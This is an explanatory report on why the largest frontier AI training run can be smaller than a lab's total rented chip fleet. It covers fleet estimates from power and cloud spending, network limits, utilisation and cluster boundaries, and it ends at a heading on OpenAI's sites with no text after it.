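# Contiguous cluster size versus total rented capacity for frontier training runs

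## Why the largest training run can be smaller than the rented fleet

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large language models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design comparable chips of their own. A laboratory's fleet is all the AI chips it can use on a given date, at every site and from every provider. A training run is the long, continuous computation that produces one model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the model behaves. The final run produces the model that the company releases.

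The largest training run can be much smaller than the rented fleet because a run needs chips that work in lockstep on one fast network for weeks or months. A fleet figure adds up chips of different types across buildings and contracts, so it doesn't show how many of them could be used together in one run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train its frontier models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that this cluster held only about 15% of Meta's AI computing capacity at the time.

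### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX this year. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) mainly use chips that their parent companies own.

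A parent company's AI laboratory, however, can use only part of the company's fleet. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning computing in 2025 went to its cloud business, much of which serves outside customers, and Meta uses a large part of its own chips for advertising and content recommendations. Some fleet owners also rent computing from others or rent out their own. Meta has signed rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

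A company that owns its data centers can clear a building for one training run, although this takes capacity from its other businesses. A tenant gets the chips named in its contract at whatever sites the provider has built. A laboratory that rents can still get a large cluster, because providers sometimes build a whole campus for one customer, as Amazon did for Anthropic in Indiana.

### What happens in one training step

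Training consists of a long series of nearly identical steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents them unusually well for Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The hardware Meta used is now old, but the procedure still shows how a step works.

1. The cluster takes in a batch of text, about 16 million tokens in this case (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and each group of chips receives its own portion.
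2. The chips compute the model's predictions for that text. They then work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The result, one correction per weight, is the gradient.
3. The groups combine their gradients, so that the correction reflects the whole batch. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce.
4. The chips update the weights, and the next step begins from the new values.

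In synchronous training, no group can start the next round until the gradients from every group have arrived, because step four supplies that round's starting point.

Meta used 16,384 H100s. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about ten of these chips, and training needs much more memory than that, so Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. The eight chips in each server split the arithmetic of each layer, and sixteen servers handled successive groups of layers. The cluster held 128 copies, each processing different text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, according to the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models. Each step therefore took roughly 3.9 × 10^19 operations, or about six seconds at the speed Meta reported. The whole run took on the order of a million steps.

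Suppose one chip in the 16,384 is a straggler, meaning it runs slower than the rest, in this case by 10%. Each step stretches towards 6.6 seconds, and the other 16,383 chips sit idle for the extra time. Meta found that a single straggler could slow thousands of GPUs while appearing to function normally. The experiments in *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) also found stragglers in all nine runs, on much smaller jobs. Some systems let fast groups go ahead for a few steps without waiting, or remove slow chips from the job. *Malleus* (2024) surveys both approaches and proposes another.

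A chip that fails is worse than a slow one, since the whole job may have to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. Over 54 days Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced some 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still did useful work more than 90% of the time. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would suffer an interruption every half hour. That forecast is too pessimistic, because software faults need not grow with the number of chips and recovery has improved. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for Llama 4, which can continue an all-reduce through some faults and starts a job of 96,000 chips up to eleven times faster. The size of a synchronous run therefore depends on engineering skill as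 well as chip count.

### Levels of connection

How far a training run can spread depends on the bandwidth and latency of its network links. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the time even the smallest message takes to arrive. As distance grows, bandwidth falls and latency rises in steps.

The chips that trained Llama 3 were installed eight to a server and connected by NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection. Two servers made a rack, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods filled a building. Each chip had a link of 400 gigabits per second to other servers. The newer Blackwell chips in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers have links of 800 gigabits per second, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

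Within a pod, all the chips could use their full 400 gigabits per second simultaneously. Meta installed only one-seventh of the capacity needed to do the same between pods, which engineers call 1:7 oversubscription. If all the chips sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 57 gigabits per second. Meta reduced the ratio to 1:2.8 in its later network. It extended that network to neighbouring buildings at the same ratio, because a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often does not fit in one building. Si and colleagues also give relative delays for this network, which the table combines with the Llama 3 layout. The table's last row draws on Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which covers the company's one-gigawatt cluster.

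| Level | What it joins | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 chips, by NVLink | Highest of any level | Lowest of any level |
| Rack | 16 chips in 2 servers | 400 gigabits per second per chip, 800 on newer hardware | Baseline for the rows below |
| Pod or zone | About 3,000 chips | Full rate between all racks | 7 times the rack's |
| Building | About 24,000 chips in 2024 | 1/7 of full rate in 2024, later 1/2.8, when all chips send at once | 15 times; tens of microseconds |
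| Campus | Neighbouring buildings, 100,000 chips or more | 1/2.8 of full rate on the same terms | 30 times |
| Region to region | Separate groups of data centers | 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair, for all chips together | Grows with distance, up to milliseconds |

Llama 3 shows how much the differences in the bandwidth column matter. Each chip handled the gradients of about 3.2 billion weights, or 12.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending that once takes a quarter of a second at 400 gigabits per second and about 1.8 seconds at 57, in a six-second training step. Meta avoided much of this delay by sending data while the chips were still calculating. It also kept the most demanding traffic, which comes from splitting single layers across chips, within each server. The long links carried the gradient exchange, which tolerates delay best.

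Between regions, the obstacle is distance rather than bandwidth. Developers can buy bandwidth on the order of 16 petabits per second, which would give each of 100,000 chips 160 gigabits per second, more than a Llama 3 chip could count on across its own building. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to another near Atlanta, and Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the separation at about 700 miles. Light in glass fibre takes nearly six milliseconds to travel that far, on the order of a hundred times the delay inside a building. Whether a synchronous run can tolerate this delay depends on how often the sites must exchange data.

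A contiguous cluster is a set of chips on the same fast network at one site, in one building or in neighbouring buildings. A campus is a group of neighbouring buildings, and it holds several clusters if no such network joins them. This difference can greatly affect how many chips one job can use. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Fairwater's design as a single flat network that can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's latest GPUs, more than an ordinary group of cloud buildings would offer to one job.

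### Measuring a run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two. A run's total is in FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is in FLOP per second, and some writers abbreviate both as "FLOPs".

Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts restate them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's published peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, and multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66. The conversion ignores memory and networking, which both affect how well a chip trains a large model.

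Utilisation is the share of a chip's data-sheet speed that becomes useful training arithmetic, and in real runs it is well below 100%. Processors often wait for data from memory or the network, and few workloads divide perfectly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. Llama 3's utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, and it dropped to 38% when Meta trained the model on longer texts.

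With these definitions the formula is short:

*training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds*

Take 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Large runs mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, at which the H100's paper speed is about 989 teraFLOP per second, half its 8-bit figure. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds. The product is

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP,

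or about seven times the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta budgeted for Llama 3 405B. At 30% utilisation the answer would be 2.3 × 10^26 and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10^26, so the choice of utilisation within the usual range moves the result by two-thirds.

Using the 8-bit speed by mistake causes a larger error, because it doubles the answer. This is an easy mistake when the chip count is in H100e, a unit based on 8-bit speed. Multiplying the H100e count by the H100's 16-bit speed avoids the error for any chip that also runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit rate. Meta's 41% excludes downtime; if the cluster did useful work 90% of the time, the average over the calendar was about 37%. An estimate that starts from calendar days should use a figure that includes downtime, and 35% is reasonable on that basis.

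### From the fleet to one run

The hardest part of using the formula is choosing the right chip count. For a fleet of one million H100e, the 90-day total rises to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI observes that a laboratory with that much compute could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once (GPT-4 was OpenAI's 2023 flagship). The arithmetic is correct, but those runs could be spread across dozens of sites, and a single synchronous run cannot be spread out as freely. Five filters reduce the total fleet to the chips available for the largest run.

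- Chips not yet running: a chip starts useful work some time after its sale, between half a quarter and two quarters later in Epoch AI's model, so a count of purchases overstates what a laboratory can use today.
- Chips serving users or running experiments: OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and the research share, as Denain and Wu point out in an analysis for Epoch AI, also has to cover experiments, synthetic data and models that no one ever releases.
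- Chips that the laboratory cannot hold long enough: a final run occupies the same block of hardware for weeks or months, which rules out capacity that the provider may reclaim at short notice or that a contract returns too early.
- Chips at other sites: unless a sufficiently fast link joins the sites, chips outside the largest contiguous cluster cannot take part in each step on equal terms.
- Chips of other types: Anthropic's fleet mixes Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, and a synchronous job across all three would have to reconcile different software and networks and then move at the pace of the slowest group.

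Multiplying together a percentage for each filter generally gives the wrong answer, because the filters overlap. In a fleet of one million chips, for example, 400,000 might serve users and 600,000 might be outside the largest site. Multiplying the remaining shares, 60% and 40%, leaves 240,000 chips for the run. But a laboratory that wants a large run will serve its users from the smaller sites, which frees all 400,000 chips at the largest site. If it served all its users from the largest site instead, no chips there would be left for the run.

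A laboratory can also change some of the filters faster than others. It can decide internally to move users to other chips or postpone experiments, and the chips this frees are available soon afterwards. It cannot move a building, and a provider takes far longer to build a new cluster than a manager takes to reassign an existing one.

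## Counting the fleet and subtracting what is already in use

Labs do not publish lists of the chips they rent, so outsiders have to estimate the number from what labs do disclose, usually electrical power or spending. Rough figures for both are public for OpenAI, so analysts can estimate its fleet in two ways and compare the results.

### Counting OpenAI's chips from its power

OpenAI disclosed that the total power of the data centers it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by December 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a chip count in five steps.

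1. Decide what the figure measures. A data center powers its computing equipment (the "IT power") and also its cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the other reading leaves OpenAI with a surprisingly small fleet, just over a million H100e. If OpenAI did mean the whole facility, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
2. Allow for error. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW can hide up to 50 megawatts (MW) in either direction, and OpenAI's internal total may itself be slightly off. After both adjustments the middle estimate is 1,950 MW.
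3. Assign the power to types of chip. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips almost exclusively and keeps them for years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with an allowance for the time chips take to install.
4. Divide by the power each chip needs. With its share of the server, an H100 takes about 1,275 watts and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, about 1,833. Other computing equipment adds some 14%, which brings the two figures to about 1,450 and 2,090 watts.
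5. Convert to H100e. On paper speed, one GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

The estimate is 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range and draws from those ranges many times, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

The third step has a large effect. If all 1,950 MW had powered H100s, the fleet would have been about 1.34 million H100e, and if it had all powered GB200s, about 2.36 million. Multiplying power by a fixed number of chips per megawatt assumes a fleet of a certain age, and that assumption goes out of date quickly here because the fleet tripled its power in a year.

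### Counting the same chips from the cloud bill

The other method divides spending by price:

*fleet in H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)*

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its fleet roughly quadrupled during each year, so dividing a year's spending by the rental price gives roughly the average fleet, not the fleet in December. Epoch AI therefore fits a growth curve through the two totals and divides the spending rate at the end of each year by the rental prices of the time. It estimates 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis put 2025 contract prices at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those prices, a fleet of 1.64 million costs $19 billion to $23 billion a year, well above the 2025 bill, so the estimate depends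 heavily on the growth curve.

The two counts for 2025 are within about 6% of each other. For the end of 2024 they are much further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power (276,000 to 485,000) and 506,000 from spending (297,000 to 773,000). Epoch AI trusts the power figure more because OpenAI directly disclosed its year-end capacity, while the spending figure depends on the shape of the growth curve.

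The 2024 spending figure has two other weaknesses. First, reporters took the bill from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Those documents also listed $1 billion of research computing as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion. Second, the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and outsiders don't know which contracts OpenAI was paying on. If the true price were $2.00 and an analyst used $1.50, the count would be a third too high, which is about the size of the gap.

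### Five laboratories compared

Only OpenAI has disclosed its power directly. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a wider error because the figure comes from a rival. It then assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver around 754 H100e per MW, against 977 for the rest of the fleet. This gives an average of 865 H100e per MW, or 1.19 million H100e in total.

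The cloud bill fits this less well for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) has since reported $7.33 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the year, citing the company's prospectus. That raises the ratio only to about 45%. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for custom chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

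For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts from the parent company's chip purchases and estimates the laboratory's share, and that second step is mostly guesswork. SpaceXAI's figure relies on company statements about its data centers and has the narrowest interval. The 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 announcement. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher middle estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

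| Laboratory | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
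| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its sites |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is uncertain.

Fleets have grown a lot since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, about triple its 2025 bill. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and about 1.1 million of those remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data center.

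The best new spending figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. That agrees with Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which reported a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months. Those figures imply a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, and so a third quarter of about $9.8 billion.

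Prices have risen too much for the spending method to give a precise estimate from that figure. From October 2026, Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e. That is around $4.50 per H100e-hour, about three times the 2025 contract price. At an annual rate of $40 billion, Anthropic's spending would pay for about 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour and about 1 million at $4.50. The company certainly pays a mixture of prices, so its spending alone cannot determine the size of its fleet to within a factor of two.

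### Chips that are not running, and chips that someone else runs

How much to subtract depends on how the chips were counted. A count based on sales includes chips in transit, in storage and partway through installation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The gap is large because sales were growing so fast that the newest chips made up much of the total. Google, for example, owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI estimates that 69% were running. A 46% share of those gives DeepMind 1.58 million.

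There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in 2025, falling to "within weeks" by the end of the year. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months after delivery.

OpenAI's 1.9 GW, by contrast, is capacity already in use, so it excludes chips that were delivered but not yet installed. The installation delay matters to that estimate only for working out which chips were using the power. Taking a quarter's deliveries off the 1.74 million would therefore subtract the uninstalled chips twice.

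Cloud companies also use their own chips to serve the laboratories' models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude. The laboratory may have no operational control over these chips, in which case it cannot move them to research. They don't belong in an estimate of the largest run, but the correction differs between the two companies:

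- OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve its models, and its power figures probably leave them out. Epoch AI's high estimate is that they would add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, or some 435,000 H100e, with 50% as an outer limit. An analyst should simply not add them. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue they bring in.
- Anthropic pays for the chips that clouds use to serve Claude, so its reported spending already includes them, and Epoch AI makes no attempt to exclude them from its estimate. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, or about 120,000 H100e, and an analyst should subtract them.

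Epoch AI estimated the 10% indirectly, from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners in revenue shares in 2025. If partners keep 20% to 40% of the revenue from Claude sales on their platforms, those sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of the revenue from serving Claude. Serving took less than half of Anthropic's compute, so these sales accounted for about a tenth of the total. The figure is uncertain, since Epoch AI had guessed about 25% a few months earlier, in May 2026. It may also have grown, because OpenAI's estimates in early 2026 implied that more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue then came through cloud platforms.

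### Dividing the rest between users and research

The largest deduction is the compute that serves the laboratory's own users. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for this, which leaves about 870,000 H100e for research and development. The research share was higher in 2024, when about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute went to research and training.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and show a larger share of compute going to research. Tom's Hardware estimated from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and free access to Claude at most another 7%. That leaves at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least 52%. Applying these percentages to the fleet at the end of 2025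 gives 610,000 to 790,000 H100e. Anthropic may therefore have had nearly as much research compute as OpenAI, even though its fleet was about a third smaller.

Both conversions treat a share of dollars as a share of chips, which is only roughly right when a company pays different prices for different hardware. Anthropic's figure also includes its own staff's use of Claude, and chips running Claude for employees are no more available for training than chips running it for customers.

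### The small share that goes to final runs

Most research compute does not go to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to those runs and the rest went to other research.

To reach its estimate, Epoch AI added up the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, since models come out some time after the company pays to train them. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The low values give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the training compute and calculated the cost of renting that much. The estimate for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo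 ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. They matched each company's spending over a year to the models it released one quarter later, then priced the training with this formula:

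*cost = training FLOP ÷ (chip speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training and much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
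| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the company's Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only rented computing. If it also did research on its own hardware, final runs took a smaller share than the table gives. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but they differ greatly in size and business, and final runs took less than a quarter of the money at each.

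These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between tests. Final runs therefore probably account for more than a tenth of the FLOP that OpenAI's research chips performed in 2024.

The 10% is a share of a year's spending, and it is a bigger mistake to read it as the share of the fleet that one run can occupy. A run can take a large part of the fleet for a few months and still be a small part of the year's bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later, so it had somewhere around 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably trained. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was then between a fifth and a half of everything OpenAI could use. Multiplying OpenAI's research compute by 10% would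 have given a far smaller run than the actual one.

### Why a laboratory seldom stops everything for one run

In principle, a laboratory could turn off its products, halt its experiments and give every chip it controls to one model, but turning off the products alone could lose it a lot of revenue. According to Anthropic's accounts, the company earned $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, so its compute bill was about $5.6 billion. Closing its services for that quarter would have lost it about twice as much revenue as it spent on its entire fleet. At least 66% of its compute was already going to research and internal use, so the closure would have increased its research compute by about half at most. Customers who moved to a competitor in the meantime might not have come back.

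Halting experiments doesn't reduce revenue immediately, but a company needs them to find out what is worth training. Denain and Wu argue that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily on experiments because there are many plausible directions and few ways to know in advance which will work at scale. A company that stopped them for a quarter would finish its large run knowing less about what to train next.

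The wait for more compute is also short when fleets grow this quickly. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which is equivalent to doubling every six months. At that rate, a company that gave up its products to double the size of a training run could often have kept them and done the same run six months later.

A laboratory might move serving chips to training if a run mattered enough. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply. Yet it has been putting two-thirds of its spending into research and internal use, so it already gives up sales to train models and could give up more. The prospectus does not disclose how the company decides the split.

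But laboratories have little spare serving capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was buying less compute than it needed to meet demand, despite record investment. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those of its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A laboratory that moved serving chips to a training run would have to replace them at similar prices or turn customers away.

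Moving serving chips to research would also add a limited amount of compute. Moving all of them would at most double OpenAI's 2025 research compute and raise Anthropic's early 2026 research compute by about half. In practice, a laboratory would move only some of them so that it could keep its products running. Experiments are a larger source of compute, and postponing some of them does not send customers to a competitor. Experiments and other work outside final runs took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

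For a central estimate, it is reasonable to subtract the serving chips and assume that the run can use a large part of the research compute for a few months. An upper estimate can add back serving chips at the same site as the run, but not those that cloud companies operate for their own customers.

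## Finding the largest single cluster

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet was about a third smaller than OpenAI's, but Anthropic probably had the larger single site. Its campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000 H100e. The largest site OpenAI used, Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, held about 370,000 according to Epoch AI's list of data centers, and OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. Estimating the largest run therefore requires knowing how much of the fleet is at each site, as well as its total size.

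### What makes chips one cluster

Chips can work as one cluster if they share a fast network, run at compatible speeds, serve one customer and have enough power on site. Neighbouring buildings may not meet all of these conditions.

Distance limits the network largely because optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, are more expensive when they have to reach farther. Patel and Nishball (2024), in the SemiAnalysis article *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the reach of the cheapest kind at about 50 metres. Transceivers that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances more than ten times as much. Connecting 100,000 chips at full speed would also take four layers of switches, with more transceivers between the layers. Builders therefore provide full speed only within an "island" of chips, usually inside one building, and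 install less bandwidth between islands. One design in the article joins four islands of 24,576 H100s at one-seventh of full bandwidth. The four islands are still one cluster because a single job can run across them, with only the gradient exchange using the slower links.

Chips of different speeds can share a network, but in a synchronous job the faster ones wait for the slower ones. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis has about 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) called it the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", excluding Google's. Its rated speed is about 276,000 H100e. If a job divided its work evenly, each Blackwell chip would do the work of one H100 and then sit idle, so the job would get only about 230,000 H100e. Engineers could recover part of the difference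 by giving the faster chips more work, but that complicates the software.

A GB200 module contains two B200 GPUs, and according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry figures for "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually refer to single GPUs. An analyst who reads such a figure as a number of modules will double the cluster's estimated size.

Neighbouring buildings can also have different tenants. OpenAI planned to expand its campus at Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW, then dropped the expansion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft has since made a deal with Crusoe, the campus's builder, for the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's part to reach about 1.5 million H100e by late 2027. The two sites will look like one campus in satellite images, but OpenAI will have the right to use only part of it.

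The last condition is power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 150 MW. In mid-2024 no single building could take a new installation of that size, so "100k GPU clusters" generally meant a campus, as Patel and Nishball noted. The power plant can be some distance from the chips. To run Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it operate them for up to a year without a permit, and ran power lines to the site. A finished building adds nothing to a cluster until it has power. In August 2026, a group of Meta's data-center tents in Ohio looked complete from the air but was still waiting for a connection to its gas plant.

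### One campus or several clusters

Public lists of large sites mostly count data centers, a looser category than clusters. Epoch AI defines a data center as a building, or several buildings near each other, with AI chips and a shared hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart, and they "may or may not be networked together". This definition suits the evidence, which comes mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Satellite images show roofs, generators and cooling units, but not which buildings a fast network connects.

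The measured size of Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. In *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that Claude was running on one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and that Rainier extended across three states. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same day that nearly 500,000 of the chips were in seven buildings at the Indiana campus. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of those seven buildings at 300,000 H100e. The table converts these figures to H100e, treating each building as one-seventh of the campus.

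| Boundary | Project Rainier, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| One building in Indiana | about 43,000 H100e |
| The Indiana campus | about 300,000 H100e |
| The whole project, in three states | about 660,000 H100e |

The project total is too high for an ordinary synchronous run because the sites are too far apart to act as one cluster. The single-building figure is almost certainly too low, since Meta and Microsoft have both shown that an operator can join neighbouring buildings, and Amazon had good reason to do the same for its largest customer. The best central assumption is that the largest cluster spans the campus, though this rests on a guess about Amazon's network. The assumption is safer for Microsoft's Fairwater sites, where Microsoft describes a single flat network.

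The 10 km rule can also split sites that a company might treat as one. OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County is 20 km from Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists it separately, with a projected 3.6 million H100e. None of that capacity was running in July 2026. Light travels 20 km of fibre in about a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone would not rule out a job across both sites, but OpenAI would need to install enough bandwidth between them.

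### Anthropic's sites

At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 470,000 H100e. That was about 40% of Anthropic's fleet, based on Epoch AI's middle estimate of 1.19 million H100e. The share would be 27% at the high end of Epoch AI's estimate and 56% at the low end.

Amazon also has a campus of about 200,000 H100e in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably its only user, but is less sure of this than it is for Indiana because the claim comes from one industry analyst. The two campuses account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, depending on how much of the Mississippi campus Anthropic uses. The rest of the fleet, half a million H100e or more, consisted largely of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. Epoch AI's list omits the locations of most of those chips.

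| Site | Owner of the chips | End of 2025 (H100e) | 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 471,000 | 818,000 from October |
| Madison County, Mississippi | Amazon | about 210,000 | 210,000 in June; forecast of 510,000 for September |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon | none | about 170,000 from May |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | none for Anthropic | 276,000 from May |
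| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | up to 20,000 | 293,000 from the end of October |

New Carlisle's growth did not make Anthropic's fleet more concentrated. The five sites total 1.8 to 2.1 million H100e in late 2026, depending on whether Madison County met its forecast, and New Carlisle accounts for 40% to 46% of that. Its share of the whole fleet must be lower, because the table omits the company's other sites and the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents.

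The other sites would also be hard to add to a run in Indiana. Lake Mariner has about 126,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists three types of Nvidia chip. Anthropic rented much more capacity in 2026, which raised its largest cluster of a single chip type from about 470,000 H100e to about 820,000. Most of the other capacity it added is useful for smaller runs, experiments and serving customers.

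### OpenAI's sites

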